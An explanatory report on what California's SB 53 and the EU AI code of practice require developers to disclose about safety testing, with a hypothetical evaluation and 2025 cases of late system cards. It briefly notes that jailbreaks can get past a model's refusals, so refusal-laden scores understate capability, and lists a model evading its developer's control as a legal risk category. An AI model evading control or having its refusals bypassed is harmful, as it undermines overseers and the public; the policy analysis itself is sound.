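# What California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice Require AI Developers to Disclose About Safety Testing

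## System cards, risk thresholds and the two sets of rules

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report that an AI developer publishes about a model's abilities, the safety tests the developer ran on it and the safeguards it added. Developers began publishing these reports voluntarily, and in 2025 several of them released leading models but published the reports late or not at all. Two sets of rules from that year now govern what developers must disclose. SB 53, a California law, requires the developers of the largest models to publish a report with each release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out what developers who sign it will report to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

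*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of how developers document their models, takes a 2019 proposal by Mitchell and colleagues as the baseline for model cards. It found that technical categories appeared in more than 90% of 100 model cards, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. The cards for leading models have also grown very long. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's card for those two models at over 200 pages.

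### From a test score to a threshold claim

The most important tests here are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. They take several forms. Red-teamers try to push the model into harmful behaviour. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. A benchmark, which is common in system cards, is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

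A benchmark score means little until the developer has decided what would count as dangerous. Most leading developers do this in a frontier AI framework, their published rules for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The framework defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for extra safeguards. To link tests to these thresholds, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recommend in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, that developers state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the ability in question. A threshold claim is the developer's statement that a model has or has not reached a threshold.

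Suppose a company called Larkfield has a framework under which a model reaches the biology threshold if it could give a novice expert-level help in making a biological weapon. Larkfield tests for this with 200 questions about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. It sets the cut-off at 60% because biologists with doctorates averaged about that. Its new model, Lark 2, scores 48%, so Larkfield concludes that the model has not reached the threshold and releases it without the extra safeguards. On the morning of the release, Larkfield publishes a system card with the score and one sentence of interpretation: "Lark 2 does not reach the biology threshold."

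The 12-point gap between the score and the cut-off is probably too large to be explained by luck in the choice of questions. With 200 questions, the margin of error on a score of 48% is about 7 percentage points either way (twice the square root of 0.48 × 0.52 / 200). The gap could be due to how Larkfield ran the test, which the card does not describe.

### Three complaints

The simplest complaint about system cards is that developers publish them late or not at all, as critics said of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. A card that appears weeks after the model doesn't help anyone who had to decide in the meantime whether to rely on the model. The delay is most harmful when a developer lets anyone download the model, since, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, such releases are often irreversible. This complaint doesn't apply to Larkfield, which published its card the same morning as the model.

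Critics also complain that developers do not make clear which version of a model they tested, meaning the exact model with its settings, tools and safeguards. Suppose Larkfield tested a checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) from six weeks before the release, and continued training afterwards. Suppose the checkpoint had already learned to refuse dangerous requests, so it refused 50 of the 200 questions, and Larkfield marked each refusal wrong. It answered 96 of the other 150 correctly, or 64%. If it had done as well on the 50 it refused, it would have scored 128 out of 200 and passed the cut-off.

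The 48% reflects both the model's knowledge and its refusals. Someone who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals, will have a model that scores closer to 64%. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full ability elicitation, and Larkfield did very little of it. McCaslin and colleagues warn that reporting results only with safeguards on makes a model look less dangerous than it may prove to be. Testing with them on is still worthwhile because it shows what an ordinary user would get, but readers need to know whether the safeguards were on.

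Real releases raise the same problem. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. A biology score from one configuration could be badly wrong for the other.

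The last of the three complaints is that outsiders cannot check threshold claims. Larkfield published its score but neither the cut-off nor the questions. A biologist who reads the card cannot tell whether the cut-off was 50% or 90%, whether the questions had much to do with weapons, or whether Larkfield chose the cut-off after seeing the score. The checklist from McCaslin and colleagues covers these points by having the developer give a sample question and response, connect its conclusion to the evidence, and state what result would have proved the conclusion wrong and whether it committed to that in advance.

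They also give a milder, real case, in which OpenAI tested its o3 model on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice benchmark about laboratory protocols. The change improved the test by making it harder and more realistic, but outsiders can follow such a change only if the developer documents it well.

Developers have a decent reason to withhold some details, since a full account of a weapons test could help someone who wants to cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving out the sensitive details, showing them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. They concede that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat a test, because the test may have used a private version of the model. A reader may still be able to follow the reasoning from score to conclusion without being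 able to rerun the test, but a reader of Larkfield's card can do neither.

Developers can also rely on an earlier model's assessment to support a threshold claim. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic bases its judgement partly on the new model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This is a sensible way to save work, but a reader who wants to check the judgement on Opus 5 also has to check the one on Fable 5.

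### Who SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that not all developers were providing reporting "consistent and sufficient to ensure necessary transparency".

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

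The revenue threshold affects how much a developer must disclose about safety testing. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as one. Only large frontier developers must also write a framework and summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. If Larkfield had trained Lark 2 with 2 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $400 million, it could have met the reporting duty without mentioning its biology test.

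*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update these definitions. The legislature would have to adopt any change, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

The law's central term is catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

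- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Lawyers' and policy groups' summaries tend to loosen this definition. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) gives the casualty and damage figures but omits the list of behaviours. Under the statute, a model that escaped its developer's control would qualify only if the escape also carried a risk of harm on the required scale. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the casualties and the behaviours as separate alternatives, which would seem to make the escape alone enough. The harm must also come from a single incident. If a model stole $2 million from each of 1,000 firms in unconnected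 attacks, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The California Legislature also excluded risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Larkfield's biology test directly addresses the weapons item on the list, but SB 53 sets no cut-off for such a test. A large frontier developer must describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds, so Larkfield would still choose the 60% cut-off itself.

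### The EU code and the duties behind it

In the EU, the binding law is the AI Act, and its Article 55 puts four duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them; and keep the models secure. Systemic risk is defined more loosely than California's catastrophic risk. It covers large-scale effects of the most capable models on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no threshold for casualties or financial damage.

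The EU rules also cover models trained with less computing power. The European Commission explains that the Act presumes a model to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European presumption but outside SB 53. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

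Article 55 is worded broadly enough that a provider could reasonably wonder what a state-of-the-art evaluation involves. The code of practice is meant to answer such questions. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, deals with Article 55. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

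If Larkfield offers Lark 2 in Europe and the model carries systemic risk, Article 55 requires Larkfield to evaluate it whether or not the company signs the code. Signing only affects how Larkfield shows that it has done so. As a signatory, it would send the AI Office a Model Report, the safety and security report that the code calls for, and the European Commission would focus on whether Larkfield was following the code. The Commission explains that a non-signatory would have to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, for instance by analyzing the gaps between its own measures and the code's. Larkfield could also expect more requests for information and for access to the model if it didn't sign. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but doing so would not change Larkfield's duties under Article 55.

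Under Article 55 of the Act, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European standard adopted at the Commission's request) is published. Only compliance with that standard creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume the provider complies with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also states that adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Some accounts give signing the code more legal force than this. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in July 2025 that the code offers a "presumption of conformity".

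The European Union removed any remaining doubt in July 2026, when it amended the Artificial Intelligence Act. Recital 41 of the amending regulation describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and explicitly states that they do not grant a presumption of conformity. CSET had also expected the Commission to adopt the code through an implementing act, a formal legal step. The amendment ended the Commission's power to do that. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment.

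With a presumption of conformity, Larkfield would be treated as compliant unless the AI Office showed otherwise. Signing the Code gives it an accepted way to demonstrate compliance and probably an easier relationship with its supervisor, but the AI Office could still look at 50 refusals scored as wrong answers and find that the evaluation fell short of Article 55.

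## Late and missing safety reports in 2025

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-documented case of a late system card. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about safety testing, and advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". That week, the newsletter Transformer noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". The newsletter called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and accused Google of breaking its promises to the US government.

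### From the release to the technical report

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a Google spokesperson, who said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that more safety information was "forthcoming". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the report was delayed because Google considered the release "experimental". According to TIME, Doshi explained that Google releases such models in a limited way to gather feedback, and publishes a card at the production launch. But Google had already given the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and had written on X that it wanted to do so "asap".

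Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It is six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, and more than half of it covers the training data, the hardware and the model's scores on subjects such as mathematics and coding. The safety figures come from automated tests, in which the model broke Google's content rules slightly less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro had. Google said the model's main safety limitations were refusing harmless requests and sounding "preachy". The card also lists tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework (the company's frontier AI framework) but gives no results, so readers could not learn from it whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

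TIME reports that Google added details of specific dangerous-capability tests in a 17-page update on 28 April. A further version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, explains how the company interpreted the results. For each type of risk, Google defines capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, and sets alert thresholds well below them as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it did reach the alert threshold for one of the two cybersecurity levels. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. The model attempted a set of hacking challenges autonomously and solved 75 of 76 easy ones, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones.

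Google Cloud's product page, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, dates the model's general availability to 17 June, which was 84 days after the experimental release. Google published its long technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the same month. In April the company had said it would publish one such report per model family, after general availability. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, dates the report to late June. That was almost three months after the experimental release but at most two weeks after the full version, not months after it as Nolan writes. Google roughly kept to its own timetable, and the dispute is over whether that timetable fitted what it had promised.

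### What the promises said about timing

Critics accused Google of breaking three voluntary promises. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

Google first committed to publishing safety reports in July 2023, when it and several other companies made a set of voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says the companies will "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The commitment covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, which almost certainly included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's April model card gives competitors' scores on ten benchmarks, and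 Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every listed rival on seven of them when only single attempts are counted.

The White House commitment has no deadline, but there are good reasons to read it as calling for a report at or near release. One stated purpose was for users to understand the limits of the systems they use, which favours publishing early. The companies also agreed to report the adversarial tests they had run to judge whether a model was fit to deploy. Those tests would have to be finished before deployment, so the results should exist by release day. In the introduction, the White House describes making results public as part of ensuring that products are safe "before introducing them to the public". Still, an introduction is a weak basis for a deadline, and a company could publish a month after release without contradicting the commitment itself.

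The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, from October 2023, is no clearer about timing. The G7 governments offered it as "voluntary guidance", and Google was among the companies that committed to it. In the passage that Nolan and Kahn quote, companies are to "publicly report advanced AI systems' capabilities, limitations" and appropriate uses, but the passage sets no date for doing so.

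Google and 15 other organisations made the third promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, described the new commitments as building on the two earlier sets. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. The companies affirmed that they would "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and appropriate uses, again without a date. This was one item in a list of current best practices. The numbered paragraphs that follow are more specific:

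- in paragraph I, the companies agreed to assess a model's risks at several stages, "including before deploying" it, and to consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate";
- in paragraph VII, they agreed to be transparent with the public about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit;
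- in paragraph VIII, they agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

Of these, only paragraph I is tied to deployment, and it covers assessing risks, not publishing the results. Google therefore had a defensible case that a late card did not break the letter of any of the three promises. Its case that a late card kept to their spirit is much weaker. If Google had meant to publish within three months of a release, it could have promised that, and most people who heard the promises would have expected a report in time to help them decide whether to use the model.

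The lack of a deadline also made the other promises hard to enforce. Outsiders cannot check that a company assessed the risks before deployment until the company publishes something. Transformer wrote in March that without a card, nobody outside Google could know whether it had done any safety evaluations.

A short delay in publishing a safety report can be reasonable, because a developer that has to publish on release day may rush its evaluations or leave out the ones that are hardest to write up. But this only justifies taking more time to write, and doesn't justify releasing a model before testing is finished.

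### Late reports and thin reports

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, had already complained that the labs' safety reporting was not keeping pace with their releases. When Google published the model card for its top model, he called it "meager documentation." The card had no detailed results from red-teaming, such as attempts to get instructions for making a bioweapon. To Bankston, this suggested that Google had not finished its safety testing before the release, and perhaps still hadn't. He said Google might instead have finished the tests but adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the model reached all its users.

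Google's documents do not show which of Bankston's explanations is correct. In the April card, Google listed the framework tests among those it had run "prior to release", which favours the second. But it gave no dates, and the card was for a "preview" version released in April, so "release" may not refer to March. In May, Google added that its tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. It could have relied on those older tests to release the model in March and run the new ones afterwards.

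*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reports that two other experts, Secure AI Project co-founder Thomas Woodside and Institute for AI Policy and Strategy co-founder Peter Wildeford, were disappointed by how little the card contained. The omissions were partly a matter of policy, since Google wrote in the card that it would publish its dangerous-capability evaluations in separate reports, one of them "coming soon".

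Lateness and thin content need different remedies. If Google had published its April card on 25 March, the card would have been on time but would still have lacked the most important results. The May version addressed much of the complaint about content, but it appeared 45 days after the release.

Additional figures can also be hard to compare. In the April card, the model broke the rules for text 3.6 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. By May, Google had revised its tests, and the gap for the same March model was 7.0 points. Google warned readers that they could not directly compare the new figures with those in earlier cards.

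Bankston also worried that the plan to publish a full report only "once per model family" might mean no separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the model they come from. Experts had similar complaints about the content of Meta's card for Llama 4, which Kahn and Nolan describe as about as short and sparse as Google's.

### The letter from UK lawmakers

By the summer Google had published its technical report but still had not disclosed which outsiders had tested the model. PauseAI, an activist group, called a protest for 30 June and said in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that more than 100 people would attend. On 29 August PauseAI's British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google's AI division, Google DeepMind. TIME and Nolan both reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed it, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis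 Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. The signatories include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights.

The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timeline for its future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with dates. The lawmakers made the first request in reply to Doshi, writing that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not release Google from its obligations. Their objection was reasonable, since a company that defines deployment for itself can decide when its duties begin. SB 53 also ties its reporting duty to deployment.

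The lawmakers relied mainly on paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, although a voluntary promise gives limited grounds for a legal argument. In a background document, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI argues that Google broke the spirit of paragraph I because its first report came weeks after the release and did not mention external testing. PauseAI also argues that Google explicitly broke paragraph VIII by not saying whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked.

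The paragraph VIII charge is the stronger of the two. Google had promised to explain the role of outsiders, but in April it did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had evaluated the model. The 28 April update mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. Google's best defence is that paragraph VIII has no deadline either and that the company did eventually answer.

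In response to the letter, a Google spokesperson said that the company was meeting its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it gave the UK AI Security Institute access only after the release on 25 March, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release the model. This probably does not break paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, which asks companies to consider outside results only "as appropriate", but it is more serious than publishing a model card three weeks late.

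### OpenAI and xAI

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies and had picked Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. OpenAI had a similar delay a few weeks before Google's. In February 2025 it released deep research, a tool that carries out research tasks, without a system card. It published the card 22 days later by TIME's count, the same delay as for Google's first card. OpenAI said that it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the release, and it gave Transformer some information about the tests on request, which was more than Google offered at first.

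OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said that it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. This is a better defence than Google's "experimental" label, because the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available. But that rule can exempt a model that is weaker than the best one on the market and still more dangerous than the last one its developer reported on. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had found to pose some risks, though not enough to make it unsafe to release. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were high enough to make it unsafe.

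xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. TIME reported on 29 August that the company had yet to release any safety report for it, and gave no explanation from xAI. The company was one of the 16 that signed the Seoul commitments, so it had made the same undated promise as Google to report publicly on its models.

Miller concluded that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and called for regulation instead. Bankston had similarly told Nolan and Kahn in April that if developers kept failing to keep their promises, lawmakers would have to write and enforce transparency requirements.

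## How SB 53 was drafted and what was removed

When Bankston and Miller called for legislation in 2025, California had already tried to pass a much stricter law than SB 53. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, a bill on models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July hearing, describes the earlier bill's requirements. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, assess its risks before deployment and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the public would have had access to redacted versions of their records.

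SB 53, also by Wiener, kept mainly the disclosure parts, and legislators then cut those back too.

### From the veto to a new bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. His objections did not extend to making developers publish safety information, so a second bill could keep that requirement and still have a reasonable chance of his signature.

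After the veto, Newsom asked three experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on frontier AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, described the group's approach as "trust but verify". They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and published the final version on 17 June. They endorsed no bill but recommended more public disclosure about training data, safety practices, security, testing before release, and the effects of models once in use. As evidence that developers disclosed too little, they cited a 2024 transparency index in which major developers averaged 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce those risks.

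Bommasani and colleagues advised that the public should know how much time and access outside evaluators had before the release, whether the developer was paying them, and whether it restricted what they could disclose. They cited the research organisation Epoch's assessment of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, as an example of why such norms were needed. They also argued that disclosure would not be enough without independent assessment, because developers do not fully understand the risks of their own models and can only disclose what they know.

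Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, but for six months it contained no duty to publish safety reports. That version would have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, and protected whistleblowers at AI companies. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, before the reporting duties were added, according to LegiScan's legislative record, *CA SB53* (2025). The Assembly committee printed that vote at the top of its analyses, which makes the reporting duties look less contentious than they were. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Senate floor, attributes the whole Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act to later Assembly amendments.

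Senator Scott Wiener added the reporting duties to SB 53 on 8 July, three weeks after the working group's final report. His press release the next day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes them as based on the group's recommendations. Wiener called the bill "a work in progress" and said he would refine it with all stakeholders.

### How the text changed between July and September

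The Assembly committee heard the bill on 16 July and approved it 10 to 0, with amendments that strengthened it. Further amendments on 2 and 5 September produced most of the final text. The table compares the three versions. Under the July drafts, developers would have put their thresholds and an account of reproducibility in a "safety and security protocol", which became the frontier AI framework. Most of the other disclosures would have gone in the transparency report.

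| Subject | 8 July draft | July committee amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | The same, with revenue above $100 million | The same, with revenue above $500 million |
| Risk assessments | Their results and the steps taken in response | Also why the evidence supports the results | Summaries of the assessments and their results |
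| Capability thresholds | No specific duty | The thresholds, how the developer tests for them, what it will do if a model reaches one, and whether this model has | A description of how the developer approaches defining and assessing them |
| Outside evaluators under contract | Their results, the time and extent of their access, whether they were independent, and limits on their work or on what they could say | The same | The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved |
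| Limitations of the assessments | Required if deployment would pose a catastrophic risk | Required for every deployment | No duty |
| Reproducibility | The degree to which outsiders could reproduce the assessments | The same, including tests for dangerous capabilities | No duty |
| Audits | No duty | Every year from 2030 | No duty |
| Risks from the developer's own use of its models | Published assessments | The same, including dangerous capabilities | Confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services |

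The clause on outside evaluators closely followed the working group's advice and was probably the most useful disclosure that legislators removed. The UK lawmakers who wrote to Google DeepMind in August 2025 wanted the names of outside testers and the dates of their tests. The July drafts would have required a developer to say how long a contracted evaluator had the model before its release, though they did not expressly require names. Under the final law, a large developer can summarise the extent of outsiders' involvement without giving a date or mentioning a confidentiality agreement. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and the committee noted in September that this left outside red-teamers and auditors without those protections.

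A developer could have complied with the reproducibility clause even by stating that outsiders would be unable to reproduce any of its assessments. Readers would still have learned which claims they had to take on trust.

Auditors would have checked whether a developer had substantially complied with its own protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too vague to judge compliance. They would have had access to all the materials they reasonably needed, but would have sent only a high-level summary to the state's Attorney General. The Attorney General would then have published anonymised and aggregated information, so the state lost more information than the public did when the audits were removed.

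Legislators also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines what the risk assessments in the report have to cover. The July definition covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. That wording might have covered the model that steals $2 million from each of 1,000 firms, a case the final law leaves out. The July drafts also counted a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but under the final law a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. On a literal reading, a model that helped a human hacker shut down a power grid would not pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Google's cybersecurity threshold for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about this sort of assistance.

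Other changes made the bill stricter. In July, the committee lowered the casualty figure in the definition from 100 people to 50, and the final law kept the lower figure. The July drafts required developers to write, implement and publish a protocol, and the final law also requires them to comply with it. The July committee amendments would have exempted developers with less than $100 million in revenue from reporting. Under the final law, every frontier developer must publish at least a short report, although only the largest companies have the full duties.

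Under the committee's amendments, Larkfield, the imaginary company with $400 million in revenue, would probably have had to publish its 60% cut-off, explain why a score of 48% put Lark 2 below the biology threshold, and disclose any limitations of the test, which should have included the 50 refusals. Under the final law, it can leave out the biology test. If its revenue were $600 million, it would have to summarise its assessment and the result, but it would not have to mention the refusals unless leaving them out made the report misleading.

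### What the final transparency report must contain

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, or at the same time. The same applies to a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must contain:

- the developer's website;
- a way for a person to communicate with the developer;
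- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it can produce, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any restrictions or conditions that generally apply to its use.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risks from the model, which it carries out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
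- the other steps it took to follow its framework for this model.

The first list includes nothing about safety testing. A smaller developer could comply by publishing a page of product information, most of which it would want to give customers anyway.

How much a large developer must disclose depends on what counts as a summary, and the California Legislature did not set a minimum length or level of detail. Developers do not have to say which version of the model they tested or whether it reached a threshold, although it would be hard to summarise the results honestly without mentioning that a model had reached one. The law encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these disclosures.

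The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill for a second hearing on 11 September, is misleading about what large developers must report. In its commentary, the committee wrote that they must report the results of their risk assessments and evaluations of how well their safeguards work. That was roughly true of the July drafts, but the final text requires only summaries, as the committee correctly states in its list of the bill's provisions.

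### Why legislators narrowed the bill

The committee said in September that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Its list of changes includes dropping the audits, raising the revenue threshold, simplifying the disclosures and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) described the law as "weakened after tech industry lobbying" in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a report for the San Francisco Public Press.

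The letters that the committee reproduced are good evidence for this. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups asked Wiener to drop the new transparency report and let developers rely on existing documents such as model cards, which would need to include only "a high-level summary of evaluations" and the involvement of any third-party assessors. The final law kept the report but came close to this request. It lets developers use a model card as the report, and requires summaries of the assessments and the extent to which third parties were involved. In September the California Chamber and two other groups thanked Wiener for reducing the level of detail.

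The trade groups had several reasons for wanting less detail:

- Detailed disclosures could help attackers. The trade groups compared publishing cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras and the routines of its guards.
- A developer that had described its safeguards in detail might feel bound to keep them when better ones became available.
- Whether outsiders can reproduce an assessment may depend on the model and on how the developer found the risk, so a general statement in a protocol could be wrong for a particular model.

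The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, added that detailed reports at release would hurt developers' ability to compete. It also complained about a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53.

The security argument offers some reason to remove the clause on cybersecurity practices, but little reason to remove most of the others. An attacker learns nothing useful if a developer says that an evaluator had the model for five days and could not publish its findings freely. The July drafts also let developers redact information as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Chamber of Progress replied that developers would still have to describe and justify each redaction, which might itself reveal sensitive information. That risk seems small, since the drafts required developers to explain a redaction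 only to the extent that the reason for it allowed.

Bommasani and colleagues had raised a legal problem that would have made a better argument for narrowing the bill, though the letters that the committee reproduced do not mention it. Because the US Constitution protects free speech, courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not undue. A release date clearly meets that test, but a developer's reasons for deploying a model might not. This would be a decent reason to drop the clause on reasoning, but not the dates of an evaluator's access, which are plain facts.

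The reason legislators dropped the audits is less clear. The industry letters in the July analysis were about the 8 July draft, which had no audit requirement, and legislators had already removed the requirement by the time of the September letters. But opposition to audits was not new. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, an analysis of the earlier bill, had proposed starting third-party audits in 2028, so industry had plenty of time to form a view. Some respondents to the working group's draft had also warned that there were few established evaluators and no agreed standards for their work. In July the committee responded by delaying the audits until 2030 so that a market for them could develop. It argued that SB 53 could not achieve its aims without third-party verification, and compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. In September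 it recorded the removal of the audits but did not address this argument.

Supporters gave reasons for accepting a lighter law. Anthropic wrote to the legislature that SB 53 put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure and avoided the technical mandates that had "plagued" the previous year's bill. It also approved of sparing smaller companies, which it thought less likely to build powerful models. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, had told the committee in July that the requirements were minimal compared with what large developers were doing voluntarily. These are good reasons to choose a disclosure law over a licensing law, but weaker reasons to cut the disclosures, because a law that relies on disclosure instead of mandates needs the disclosures to be informative. If outsiders are supposed to do the verifying, the audits and the clause on evaluators' access were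 the parts of the bill that provided for it.

Supporters also had a practical reason to compromise. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's last bill, and a stronger text would have achieved nothing if he vetoed it too. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published the week after the September amendments, argued that dropping the audits had made industry's complaints about "stifling innovation" look even weaker. It also argued that the case for signing was strong on paper, partly because the bill drew directly on a report Newsom had commissioned.

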